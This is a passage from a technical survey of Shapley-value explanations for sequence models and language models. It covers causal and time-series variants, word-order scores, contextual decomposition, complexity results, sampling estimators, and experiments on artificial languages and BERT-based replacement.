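Whether the assumption about causes holds depends on who wrote the text. Someone who writes "the keys near the cabinets" may have had the whole scene in mind before writing the first word. The nouns would then match because of a common cause, and changing one would not change the other. In *Asymmetric and causal Shapley value explanations*, a guide to software for these methods, Olsen notes that causal values equal interventional ones if common causes explain all the dependence between features, and observational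 ones if the features influence one another instead. For Model C, the causal score for "keys" could therefore be 0 or 0.2, depending on an assumption that can't be checked from the text alone.

The order of causes is known in text that a language model wrote, because the model drew each token from a distribution that depended on the earlier tokens. Causal values are therefore better suited to explaining how a model's own earlier sentences led to its final answer than to explaining its response to a human's prompt.

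The software is still in use. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes both asymmetric and causal values. The user supplies a full or partial causal order and, for causal values, also states which groups of features have hidden common causes. Olsen's guide uses the bicycle data with seven features, far fewer than most prompts have tokens.

### Long histories in recurrent networks

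When a bank uses a recurrent network to detect fraud, the score for a payment depends on that payment and on a state that summarises the customer's earlier activity. If we apply Kernel SHAP only to the latest payment, we can't attribute any of the score to earlier events, a problem that doesn't arise when the model's only input is a table of features.

Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *TimeSHAP*, consider three ways to adapt the method. The first is to freeze the state and explain only the latest event. The second is to treat the whole state as one extra player, which gives the entire past a single score. They choose the third, which is to alter the sequence and run the network again from the start, so that each past event can be a player. A player can also be a single feature, such as the customer's age, across all events. A missing event or feature takes its average values from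 the training data, so TimeSHAP is a baseline method. An average of a login and a payment may not resemble any real event, so the earlier objections to unnatural inputs apply here too.

TimeSHAP handles long histories by combining old events into one player. It starts with two players, the latest event and everything before it, and calculates their exact Shapley values from four coalitions. It then moves the dividing line back one event at a time until the older group's score falls below a chosen threshold. The events in that group share a single score, and each newer event gets its own.

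In the small recurrent network that scored "not very good", a word's effect halves with every later word, which shows why this often works. If every word in a long text has weight 1 and the stand-in has weight 0, the words before the last seven contribute about 0.016 in total. With a threshold of 0.025, only the last seven words would get separate scores.

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM, used to detect bank account takeovers. At the same threshold, grouping cut the median number of players from 138.5 to 14. It also made the scores more stable between runs.

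On average, the latest event received 41% of the credit and earlier events 59%. In one history of 286 events, the payment the network was scoring received almost nothing, while a change of account settings four events earlier received 0.48 of the model's 0.84 score. A login and a payment followed that change, a pattern fraud analysts know well. The customer's age also received high scores, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older customers more often.

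These findings make the explanations plausible, but TimeSHAP can hide important events by grouping old ones together. If one old event raises the output by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, their combined score is zero. A total below the threshold therefore doesn't show that each event in the group is unimportant.

TimeSHAP was developed when recurrent networks were standard for such tasks, but researchers have continued to adapt it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to models that make a prediction at every step, and explains each prediction by the steps up to that point. The extension also handles measurements taken at irregular intervals, which are common in intensive care.

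### Word order as an input

All the versions so far keep each present word in its original position. They can show that "not" and "good" matter, but not whether swapping them would change the model's output. Lu and Datta's order-sensitive Shapley values add word order to the list of players, so a text of $n$ tokens has $2n$ players, one for the presence of each token and one for its position.

A token can move when its position player is missing. Lu and Datta define this movement in two ways. In the absolute version, tokens whose position players are present stay where they are, and the others can swap places. For the sequence a, b, c, d with the position players of a and b present, the possible results are a, b, c, d and a, b, d, c. In the relative version, a and b can also shift along the sequence together, which adds results such as c, a, b, d. If no position player is missing, the scores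 reduce to ordinary Shapley values.

Lu and Datta chose interventional filling to see how models respond to reordered text, even when it is unlike real text. They first trained LSTMs and transformers to detect repeated symbols in sequences of eight symbols. The table shows how credit was distributed within sequences that begin with a repeated symbol, such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7.

| What the model looks for | Ordinary Shapley values | Position scores, absolute | Position scores, relative |
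|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat at the start | First two symbols | First two positions | All positions |
| A repeat of neighbouring symbols | First two symbols | First two positions | First two positions |
| A repeat anywhere | First two symbols | None | None |

The three models have learned different rules, but their ordinary Shapley values are identical. The absolute position scores distinguish the model that ignores order from the other two. The relative position scores distinguish those two, because moving any symbol in front of the repeated pair shifts the pair away from the start but keeps its symbols adjacent.

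The method also exposed a misleading improvement in BERT on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT often predicted that "The lawyers visited the doctors" follows from "The doctors visited the lawyers" because the words are the same. One way of retraining it raised its accuracy on a test of such pairs from 58% to 67%, and another raised it to 72%. For a pair with swapped nouns, ordinary Shapley values made both retrained models seem equally improved. The position scores showed that the model with 67% accuracy relied on word order no more than the original did, and had only become less likely to predict that one sentence follows from another when they share words.

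Lu and Datta checked this by pairing each sentence with itself, so the correct answer was always yes. The original model got every pair right. Of the two retrained models, the one with 72% got 94% right and the other only 64%.

In a similar check on film reviews, the position of "not" in "not good" got little credit for BERT's prediction, which suggested that a misplaced "not" might cause errors. Adding phrases such as "not gonna lie" to the end of favourable sentences reduced BERT's accuracy from 100% to 85%. Putting a comma before the phrase restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

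Shuffled text is at least as unnatural as text with random words, so the scores alone would be weak evidence. The checks are more convincing because they test the models on readable sentences. These models are old, and their particular failures are a poor guide to current ones. But the method of using an explanation to predict an error and then testing for it would work for any model.

### Splitting the state instead of replacing words

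Another approach leaves the text as it is. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced contextual decomposition, which runs an LSTM on the complete sentence and splits its internal state into two parts at every step:

$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$$

The part $\beta_t$ comes only from a chosen word or phrase, and $\gamma_t$ contains everything else, including most interactions between the phrase and the other words. After the last word, the model's final layer turns $\beta$ into a score for the phrase.

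The split is easy if the network only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers. In the small network that scored "not very good", the part from "not" goes from −8 to −4 to −2, and the parts from "very" and "good" end at 0.5 and 1. These final parts equal the Shapley values with padding of weight 0.

An LSTM is harder because it passes sums through curved functions such as tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and colleagues divide it with a small Shapley calculation, in which the terms of the sum are the players. With two terms, the share of $y_1$ is

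$$\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

If $y_1=1$ and $y_2=2$, the shares are about 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to tanh(3). Computing the shares is quick because there are never more than four terms. The LSTM's gates then multiply such sums together. The method expands each product and puts the terms that involve only the phrase into $\beta$ and the rest into $\gamma$.

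Contextual decomposition therefore moves the problem of missing inputs inside the network, where zero replaces a missing term. The result can still depend on internal values, such as tanh(1) on its own, that the network may never have computed for any real sentence.

In the phrase "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Four other methods did not score "favorite" as positive. Murdoch and colleagues compared the scores of single words with the weights of a simple word-counting model. For contextual decomposition, the correlation was 0.76 on film reviews, against 0.72 for the best alternative, and 0.52 on restaurant and business reviews, where the other methods ranged from 0.34 to 0.56.

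*LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that these scores are approximate, because words interact in nonlinear ways and no such split can isolate the effect of one word exactly. Dividing credit between a phrase and its interactions also introduces error. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) proposed a generalised version of the method that divides the interactions differently. The paper found that an LSTM treated singular as the default, so a noun's number mattered mainly when the noun was plural.

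#### Number agreement in English and Dutch

In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) applied the generalised version to the kind of sentence that Models A and C imitate. They trained LSTMs with and without an attention layer, in English and Dutch. For sentences such as "The boys at the car greet", they checked whether each model scored the correct verb form higher than the incorrect one, and whether the subject contributed more to the correct form than to the incorrect one. The table gives the share of English sentences that passed each check.

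| Subject, other noun | LSTM: correct verb | LSTM: subject favours correct verb | With attention: correct verb | With attention: subject favours correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 78.3% | 95.5% | 86.0% | 92.3% |
| Singular, plural | 54.8% | 94.0% | 83.8% | 93.5% |
| Plural, singular | 93.3% | 54.6% | 82.5% | 8.8% |
| Plural, plural | 96.8% | 59.5% | 97.0% | 9.0% |

The attributions don't follow the models' behaviour. The attention model chose the correct verb in 97% of sentences with two plural nouns, but the subject appeared to support the correct verb in only 9%. The LSTM did worst when a plural noun followed a singular subject, yet its attributions in those sentences looked almost perfect. In sentences with two plural nouns, the Dutch attention model also had a low attribution score, about 21%, although the Dutch LSTM reached about 70%.

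Kersten and colleagues did not determine why the scores for plurals were low. They considered a default preference for singular verbs, but found that the models were accurate for plural subjects too. The test may be partly responsible. In the attention model, the subject contributed more to the singular verb whether the subject was singular or plural. This could hide a real effect of number, which we could measure better by comparing singular and plural subjects for the same verb.

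The method's treatment of attention is another possible cause. An attention layer turns scores into weights that add up to 1. Kersten and colleagues calculate the phrase's part as if only the phrase had affected those scores, so the resulting weights can differ greatly from the ones the model used. Unlike the calculation for the LSTM's gates, this one doesn't average over different orders.

#### From words to internal components

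Contextual decomposition has been extended from LSTMs to transformers. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use it to measure how one part of a network affects another and to find circuits, the small sets of components that perform a particular task. They compared their results with circuits that other researchers had identified by hand for three tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect match, their method averaged 97%. It took seconds, whereas an earlier method often took hours.

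This use differs from dividing a prediction among the words of a prompt, and agreement with known circuits doesn't validate word scores. It also requires choosing what counts as normal activity for a component. Hsu and colleagues usually take the average over some set of texts as normal and treat the deviation from it as the relevant part. They warn that the right way to make this initial split can be subtle and may depend on the task.

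## How hard each version is to compute

A 200-token prompt has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ coalitions, far too many to evaluate one at a time. We must either compute its Shapley values with an algorithm that handles all the coalitions together or estimate them from a small sample of coalitions. Such algorithms exist for some simple sequence models, but they cover more cases for interventional explanations than for observational ones.

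### A shortcut for weighted automata

A weighted automaton is a sequence model with one fixed matrix for each token in its vocabulary. It starts from a row of numbers $\alpha$, multiplies it by each token's matrix in turn, and uses a column of numbers $\beta$ to turn the final row into a single output:

$$f(x)=\alpha\,A_{x_1}A_{x_2}\cdots A_{x_n}\,\beta$$

The row of numbers corresponds to the state of a recurrent network. The small network that scored "not very good" is a weighted automaton because, if the row also contains a constant 1, a matrix multiplication can halve the state and add a weight.

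Model A, which copies the number of the first noun, is one too. We read only the two nouns, start from the row (1, 0), and take the second number of the final row as the output. The matrices are

$$A_{\text{plural}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_{\text{singular}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

A plural first noun changes the row to (0, 1), and a singular one changes it to (0, 0). The second noun then does not change the row.

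For the interventional version, a missing noun is plural half the time, so we replace its matrix with the average of the two:

$$R=\begin{pmatrix}0&\tfrac12\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If only "cabinets" is present, the row goes from (1, 0) to (0, ½) and stays there, which gives the value of 0.5 we found earlier. The shortcut comes from multiplying out

$$(A_{\text{plural}}+R)(A_{\text{plural}}+R)$$

This product has four terms, one for each coalition. Starting from (1, 0), the row becomes (0, 1.5) and then (0, 3). This gives the sum of the four interventional values, 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3, without listing the coalitions.

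The Shapley formula gives different weights to coalitions of different sizes, so we also have to separate the sizes. We multiply $A_{\text{plural}}$ by a symbol $t$, so that the power of $t$ counts the words present. To score "keys", we put $A_{\text{plural}}-R$ in its position and $tA_{\text{plural}}+R$ in the position of "cabinets", and the output is ½ + ½t. "Keys" therefore adds ½ whether "cabinets" is missing or present, so its score is ½. The same calculation for "cabinets" gives 0. With 200 tokens, each score takes about 200 multiplications instead of a sum over 2¹⁹⁹ coalitions.

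### What the complexity results say

An algorithm is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which we can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time, and coNP is the same for a "no". The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many solutions a puzzle has. A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists think there are none. Problems that are #P-hard are at least as difficult.

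The results also depend on the distribution the texts are drawn from. In a Markov chain, each token depends only on the one before it. In a hidden Markov model, each token depends on an unseen state, and the states follow a Markov chain. The state might be whether a passage is about one object or several.

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* that observational values for weighted automata can be computed in polynomial time if the tokens follow a Markov chain. Earlier positive results had all assumed independent tokens. Marzouk and colleagues then studied the other value functions and more general distributions. The table combines the results for weighted automata.

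| Distribution of texts | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Markov chain | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Random choice from a fixed list of texts | Polynomial | NP-hard |
| Hidden Markov model | Polynomial | #P-hard |

Baseline values can be computed in polynomial time in every case. The interventional version stays easy to compute when texts are drawn from a hidden Markov model, because the probability of a text is then also a product of matrices, one per token. We can combine this product with the automaton's into a single product of larger matrices, and the shortcut works as before.

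### Why conditioning is harder

An observational value is a ratio. The numerator is the sum of the model's outputs on all texts that contain the present words, with each output weighted by the probability of its text. The denominator is the total probability of those texts.

| Nouns present | Numerator | Denominator | Observational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "keys" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
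| "cabinets" | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |

Each numerator and denominator is easy to calculate, and we could use the shortcut to add up all the numerators, which would give 1.9. But we need the sum of the ratios, 3.4, which requires dividing each numerator by its own denominator before adding. Marzouk and de la Higuera point out that weighted automata can multiply but cannot in general divide.

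A Markov chain avoids this problem because its denominators split into factors. Suppose we consider only the three nouns in "the keys near the cabinets by the doors", and each noun depends only on the one before it and matches it in number 90% of the time. The factor for "doors" is the probability that the last noun is plural given the earlier nouns that are present. It is 0.5 if neither earlier noun is present, 0.82 if only "keys" is, and 0.9 if "cabinets" is, with or without "keys". We can therefore divide by one factor at a time as we read from left to right, remembering only the last word present and its position. Marzouk and de la Higuera build an automaton that does this, assuming that every probability in the chain is above zero.

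Now suppose instead that the nouns depend on a hidden type of passage. Half of all passages are "plural", and in these each noun is plural 90% of the time. In the other half, each noun is plural 10% of the time. The factor for "doors" is still 0.5 with no earlier noun in the coalition and 0.82 with one, but it rises to 0.89 with both, so remembering only the last noun is no longer enough. Counting the nouns present would be enough here, but words usually differ in how much they reveal about the passage, so each coalition may need its own factor. Marzouk and colleagues derive their #P-hardness result from earlier work on this type of distribution, in which the hidden state never changes.

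The Markov chain result is of limited use for real text. If whole sentences followed a Markov chain, then once we knew "near", knowing "cabinets" would not help us predict the noun before "near". The observational scores for Model A would be 0.5 and 0, the same as the interventional ones, so the easy case leaves out the dependence that made the two explanations differ. Marzouk and de la Higuera say their method extends to chains with a longer memory if the memory is reasonably short. Linking the two nouns directly takes a memory of three words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word sequences.

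A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. One component of Marzouk and colleagues' interventional algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 125 trillion for 50,000 tokens. They say they did not try to optimise their algorithms. For independent tokens, the hand calculation above avoids this cubic running time.

### Networks with ReLU units

The shortcut requires averaging the replacement words before running the model, which most neural networks don't allow. A ReLU unit, one of the most common building blocks, passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a random word gives the unit an input of +1 or −1 with equal probability, the average input is 0, for which the ReLU outputs 0, but the average of its outputs is 0.5.

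Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing interventional values is NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks that give a yes-or-no answer, even if the tokens are independent. Computing observational values is also NP-hard for these networks, because the two versions are equal when tokens are independent.

The proof by Marzouk and colleagues uses the efficiency axiom. If every string of a given length is equally likely, the Shapley values add up to the network's output for the input (1 if it accepts, 0 if it rejects) minus the share of all strings of that length that it accepts. Computing the Shapley values quickly would therefore make it possible to find out quickly whether the network accepts any string of that length. To show that this is hard, Marzouk and colleagues build networks that accept a string only if it differs from each string on a given list in at most $k$ places. Deciding whether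 such a string exists is known to be NP-hard.

Baseline values need no averaging, but they are still coNP-hard to compute for the same networks. The proof is based on a weighted vote, where it is hard to tell whether a small voter can ever change the result. The number of coalitions is therefore enough to make the problem hard, even when each one takes a single run of the model.

These results concern exact answers in the worst case. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a length of 20, one accepted string changes the sum of the scores by 10⁻²⁰. Explaining why a classifier labelled a film review negative doesn't require that precision. The proofs rule out a fast exact method for all such networks (unless P = NP), but they don't rule out useful estimates.

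In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) looked for larger classes of models whose interventional values can be computed exactly. A tensor network stores a huge table of numbers as a set of small linked tables. If the links form a chain, it works much like a weighted automaton with different matrices at each position. For these chains, and for linear recurrent networks, they show that many parallel processors can compute the values in very few steps. One reason is that the processors can multiply pairs of matrices at the same time, so a product of 200 matrices takes eight rounds instead of 199 consecutive steps.

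For binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, interventional values take polynomial time to compute if the width of the layers is fixed, but remain hard if only the depth is fixed. This is discouraging for language models, whose layers are typically thousands of units wide. Several researchers have fitted weighted automata to neural networks, and one could compute exact Shapley values for such an automaton instead. But those values would describe the automaton, so their accuracy as an explanation of the network would depend on how closely the automaton fits it.

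### Estimating the scores by sampling

The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is permutation sampling, which follows from their definition as averages over orders of arrival. We draw a random order, add the tokens one at a time, and record how much each one changes the value of the set. We then average each token's changes over many orders.

With 200 tokens, each order passes through 199 coalitions between the empty one and the full one. If we draw 100 orders and fill in the missing tokens ten times for each coalition, we need 100 × 199 × 10 = 199,000 model calls, plus a few for the empty and full coalitions. At 50 calls a second, explaining one prediction takes more than an hour. Halving the error requires four times as many orders.

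For the same number of calls, it is better to draw 1,000 orders and fill the gaps once per coalition. Every new order then also brings new fillings, so the average smooths out both sources of chance. (This doesn't work if the payoff is the logarithm of an average probability, because we need several fillings to estimate the average before taking the logarithm.)

We can further improve interventional estimates by drawing one random text at the start of each order and filling every gap from it throughout the order. In Model A, adding "cabinets" then never changes the output, so its estimated score is exactly zero. If we drew new words at every step, the missing noun might be singular before we added "cabinets" and plural afterwards, and "cabinets" would seem to have raised the output by 1. These chance differences cancel out on average, but with 100 orders and ten fillings they would still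 leave a typical error of about 0.016. An observational explanation can't simply keep the same fillings throughout an order, because each added word changes the distribution they should come from.

Kernel SHAP, which fits the scores by weighted least squares, also works from a sample of coalitions. Each coalition helps to estimate every score, whereas a step in permutation sampling measures the effect of only one token. The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With 200 tokens, the one-token coalitions together get about 50 times the total weight of the 100-token coalitions. The number of calls is the number of coalitions times the number of fillings, so 20,000 coalitions with ten fillings each again take 200,000 calls. We could use fewer coalitions, but there are 200 scores to fit, and Marzouk and colleagues note that the method has no formal guarantees.

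Grouping tokens into larger players reduces the number of model calls far more. If the 200 tokens form ten sentences and each sentence is a player, there are only 1,024 coalitions, and we can evaluate all of them with about 10,000 calls. The explanation then gives a value for each sentence but not for individual words.

### Training a network to give observational values

Computing an observational explanation also requires generating replacements for the missing words that fit the words present. One way to avoid this is to train a surrogate, a second network of the kind Frye and colleagues used in their tests of the data manifold.

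To train the surrogate $g$, we take a real text $X$, run the original model on all of it to get $f(X)$, and hide a random set of tokens. The surrogate sees only the remaining tokens $X_S$, and we penalise it by the squared error $(f(X)-g(X_S))^2$. Many different texts contain the same visible tokens $x_S$. If the surrogate answers $c$ for all of them, its average penalty is

$$E\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr)+\bigl(E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]-c\bigr)^2$$

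The variance doesn't depend on $c$, so the average penalty is smallest when $c$ equals the conditional expectation, which is $v_{\text{obs}}(S)$. In Model A, if only "cabinets" is visible, the original output is 1 in 90% of texts and 0 in the rest. Answering 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.1 for answering 1 and 0.25 for answering 0.5.

This derivation requires the penalty to be squared error, because absolute error would lead the surrogate to output 1, the median. It also requires us to choose which tokens to hide without looking at the text. If we hid plural nouns more often than singular ones, a gap would be a clue to the missing word.

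The original model runs only once for each training text, and never on unnatural text. After training, one call to the surrogate replaces all the fillings for a coalition, so 100 orders for a 200-token prompt take about 20,000 calls to a network that may be much smaller than the original. But the surrogate is only an approximation, and its errors are hard to detect. In the example, an output of 1 instead of 0.9 is a large error, but it raises the penalty only from 0.09 to 0.1. Without knowing the variance, we can't tell whether a penalty of 0.1 is close to the lowest possible.

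Small errors matter more in long prompts. If 200 tokens share a total credit of 0.5, the average score is 0.0025. An error of 0.01 in the surrogate's values could be larger than most of the scores.

The way we hide tokens during training also affects which values are accurate. If we hide each of the 200 tokens with probability one half, nearly every training example has between 80 and 120 tokens visible. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size, so the surrogate would get almost no training on most of the sizes that count. Choosing the number of hidden tokens first, with every number equally likely, avoids this problem. It also makes sense to use the original model's output for the full text, so that the scores add up to the right total.

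### Why a language model can't easily fill earlier gaps

Computing the asymmetric scores in time order requires only continuations of the text, which a language model generates by sampling one token at a time. For 200 tokens with ten continuations after each prefix, this takes about 2,000 complete texts, a hundredth of the number that permutation sampling requires.

An ordinary Shapley value also includes coalitions in which later words are present and earlier ones are missing. To fill the gap in "the … near the cabinets", we can sample nouns that the model predicts after "the", but these predictions aren't conditioned on "cabinets", so we have to correct them with Bayes' rule. In our two-noun example, the model gives singular and plural first nouns a probability of 0.5 each. The second noun is plural with probability 0.9 if the first is plural and 0.1 if it is singular. Multiplying each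 of these by 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.05, and dividing by their sum gives the correct probabilities for the first noun, 0.9 for plural and 0.1 for singular.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this calculation takes 50,000 runs for one gap and up to 2.5 billion for two. We could instead draw a sample of proposals and weight each by how well it predicts the later words. If the prompt has many later words, though, almost all the proposals will make them extremely unlikely, and one or two will get nearly all the weight. (Masked language models don't need this correction.)

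Filling each gap using only the words before it, without the correction, needs only one pass through the sentence. This gives the causal Shapley values (for Model A, 0.5 and 0 instead of the observational 0.3 and 0.2), so it would be wrong to report them as observational.

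## Experiments that compare the replacement methods on text

Most of our examples so far use models that follow rules we chose, such as Model A, so we know which words they use. We usually don't know this for a trained network, which makes it hard to tell whether an explanation is right. Some experiments train a network on an artificial language with a known grammar and check whether the explanation recovers the grammar. Others take an ordinary text classifier and compare the explanation with human judgements, or remove the highest-scoring words and measure how much the output changes.

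### Artificial languages

Jumelet and Zuidema trained small LSTMs to distinguish well-formed strings of symbols from strings with one symbol changed. The networks made no errors on the training or test strings. Jumelet and Zuidema reasoned that only a network that follows the grammar could do this, so a faithful explanation should show strong interactions between the symbols that the grammar links. They compared several ways of scoring interactions, including the Shapley interaction index, which averages the two-noun formula from Model B over all coalitions of the other symbols.

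Their measure is the average relative rank. For each symbol, all the others are ranked by how strongly they interact with it. The symbol's true partner scores 1 if it comes first and 0 if last, and random rankings average about 0.5. In a string of 20 symbols, each place below first lowers the score by about 0.05.

In the simplest language, a string is well-formed if its first two symbols are the same. The remaining symbols are random. The Shapley interaction index scored 0.70 when a zero embedding replaced the missing symbols. It scored a perfect 1.00 when the replacements came from whole strings, whether well-formed or corrupted.

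This language is Model B with three symbols instead of singular and plural, which explains the perfect scores. Suppose the three symbols are equally common and we draw replacements from well-formed strings. The first two symbols always match if both are missing, and match a third of the time if only one is. Their interaction is therefore 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 1 = 4/3. If we draw replacements from corrupted strings instead, the two never match when both are missing, so their interaction is 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 0 = ⅓. Every other pair has an interaction of zero, so the right pair ranks first in both cases.

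Both are interventional explanations, and Jumelet and Zuidema report no observational one for this language. The test also posed little difficulty for interventional filling. Any string whose first two symbols differ is a possible corrupted string, so random replacements never gave the network unfamiliar input.

#### Brackets and palindromes

In the second language, round and square brackets must be matched and properly nested, so "([])" is well-formed but "([)]" is not. A third language consists of palindromes with capitals in the second half, such as "abBA". The table gives the average relative rank for the Shapley interaction index.

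| Stand-in for missing symbols | Brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.555 | 0.472 |
| Symbol frequencies | 0.876 | 0.804 |
| Symbol frequencies by position | 0.885 | 0.817 |
| Joint interventional samples | 0.923 | 1.000 |
| Observational samples | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Hand-made swap | 1.000 | 0.933 |

The hand-made swap baseline replaces round brackets with square ones and vice versa, or one letter with another throughout a palindrome. The result has the same structure as the original but none of its symbols. Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it's unclear what the equivalent would be for English.

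The zero embedding did little better than chance on brackets and slightly worse on palindromes. Among the sampling methods, scores rose as the replacements depended on more of the string. Observational samples scored clearly higher than the others only on brackets. On palindromes they tied with joint samples, and when Jumelet and Zuidema used a simpler measure (the change in output when both symbols are removed), joint samples scored 1.000 and observational samples 0.939.

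The observational lead of 0.066 on brackets may also be within the margin of error. An interventional explanation is an average of baseline explanations, so averaging over whole well-formed baselines should give the same interactions as joint sampling from well-formed strings. The two methods scored 0.921 and 0.923 on the Shapley interaction index, but 0.876 and 0.952 on the closely related Shapley–Taylor index. The second difference, 0.076, is larger than the observational lead.

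#### Where the observational samples came from

The paper's main text describes the observational samples as based on the original corpus. According to a footnote, they came from the complete generated language, limited to strings that overlap with the symbols still present. Both descriptions imply that the samples were well-formed strings.

If we always fill the gaps in a well-formed string to make another well-formed string, a perfect classifier accepts every result. Every coalition then has a value of 1 and every interaction is 0, so there is nothing to rank. The score of 0.989 must therefore come from something else. The LSTM may have been slightly more confident about some well-formed strings than others, which could affect the ranking because the ranking ignores the size of the interactions. Alternatively, "overlap" may have allowed partial matches, so that some of the filled strings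 were ill-formed and the samples were not strictly observational.

Including corrupted strings in the replacement distribution would avoid the problem. In the language where the first two symbols must match, suppose half the strings are well-formed and half are corrupted. The observational value is 0.5 until both of the first two symbols are present, and then it rises to 1. Their interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. An observational explanation can therefore fail to reveal the rule if the replacement distribution contains no strings that break it.

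#### Does the grammar favour the observational version?

Scoring explanations against the grammar favours observational values, because they depend only on the network's output for strings that occur in the data. For example, a classifier could ignore nesting and accept any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets of each type, round and square. Every corrupted string in the experiment has exactly one changed bracket, which always makes these counts unequal, so this classifier would also be 100% accurate. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to pair brackets.

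The counting classifier and one that checks nesting have the same outputs on the data, so they have the same observational interactions. The observational version would therefore get the same score for both classifiers, even though the counting classifier doesn't use the structure that the score rewards.

The hand-made swap separates the two classifiers. Swapping the two middle brackets of "()()" gives "(][)", which the counting classifier accepts and the nesting classifier rejects. For the counting classifier, the first bracket interacts just as strongly with the last one as with its true partner, so the true partner would not reliably rank first. The score of 1.000 is therefore good evidence that the LSTM had learned to pair brackets. That evidence comes from strings that never occur in the data, and observational filling excludes such strings.

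### A classifier of English sentences

Jumelet and Zuidema then tested RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. The correct interactions are not known for English, so they used a dependency parse, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. For example, "sugar" depends on "mixed" in "I mixed the sugar into the butter". Each word should interact most strongly with the word it depends on. They limited the test to sentences of at most 14 tokens, for which they could compute the interactions exactly.

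| Stand-in for missing words | Shapley interaction index | Removing both words |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embedding | 0.746 | 0.702 |
| Padding token | 0.668 | 0.757 |
| Word frequencies | 0.714 | 0.518 |
| Joint interventional samples | 0.696 | 0.491 |

The zero embedding, which did badly on the artificial languages, gave the best result for the Shapley interaction index. The best result overall came from replacing both words with padding. Joint samples did worse than word frequencies, although they did better on brackets and palindromes. The experiment did not include an observational version, so it can't show whether that version's lead on brackets carries over to English.

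Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that a zero embedding may be a more neutral input for RoBERTa than for their LSTMs. They do not claim that a higher score means a more faithful explanation, because RoBERTa may not rely on the links in the parse. Words also often depend on a close neighbour, so a method that always favoured neighbouring words would probably score better than chance. The results on artificial languages are therefore a poor guide to which replacement to use for a large model.

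### Filling one gap with a masked language model

Sampling from matching strings is impractical for English. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, and Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, both used BERT to supply the replacements instead. To score a word, their methods follow the same steps:

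1. Replace the word with a mask token and run BERT, which gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap.
2. Put likely candidates into the sentence one at a time and run the classifier on each result.
3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighted by the candidates' probabilities.
4. Compare this average with the output for the original sentence.

Only BERT reads the mask token, so the classifier always gets a complete sentence. If BERT's probabilities are right, the average in step 3 is the observational value of the coalition of every word except this one, $v_{\text{obs}}(N\setminus\{i\})$.

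Harbecke and Alt approximate the average output with 100 random draws from BERT and subtract it from the original output. Kim and colleagues include every candidate with a probability above 0.00001 and compare the outputs by subtracting their log-odds. In "It's also, clearly, great fun", replacing the second comma with padding lowered a classifier's positive output from 0.979 to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gave 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a very low probability.

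#### A review that is good but glum

Harbecke lists the replacements for each word of "good film, but very glum", which a classifier rated positive with probability 0.98. The last column gives the scores we get from the replacements that BERT drew at least twice.

| Word | Common replacements (draws out of 100) | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" (34), "nice" (10), "great" (3) | 0.24 |
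| "film" | "looking" (11), "news" (5), "idea" (4) | 0.57 |
| "glum" | "bad" (26), "short" (11), "dull" (5) | 0.51 |

When words were deleted, "good" received nearly all the credit. When BERT replaced them, "film" scored much higher than "good", because many of the replacements for "film", such as "news" and "idea", made the classifier's output negative. "Glum" also counted strongly in favour of the positive rating, because the score compares it with the words that usually follow "good film, but very …". A reader might expect "bad" there, which is more damaging than "glum". The score does not measure whether "glum" is a positive word.

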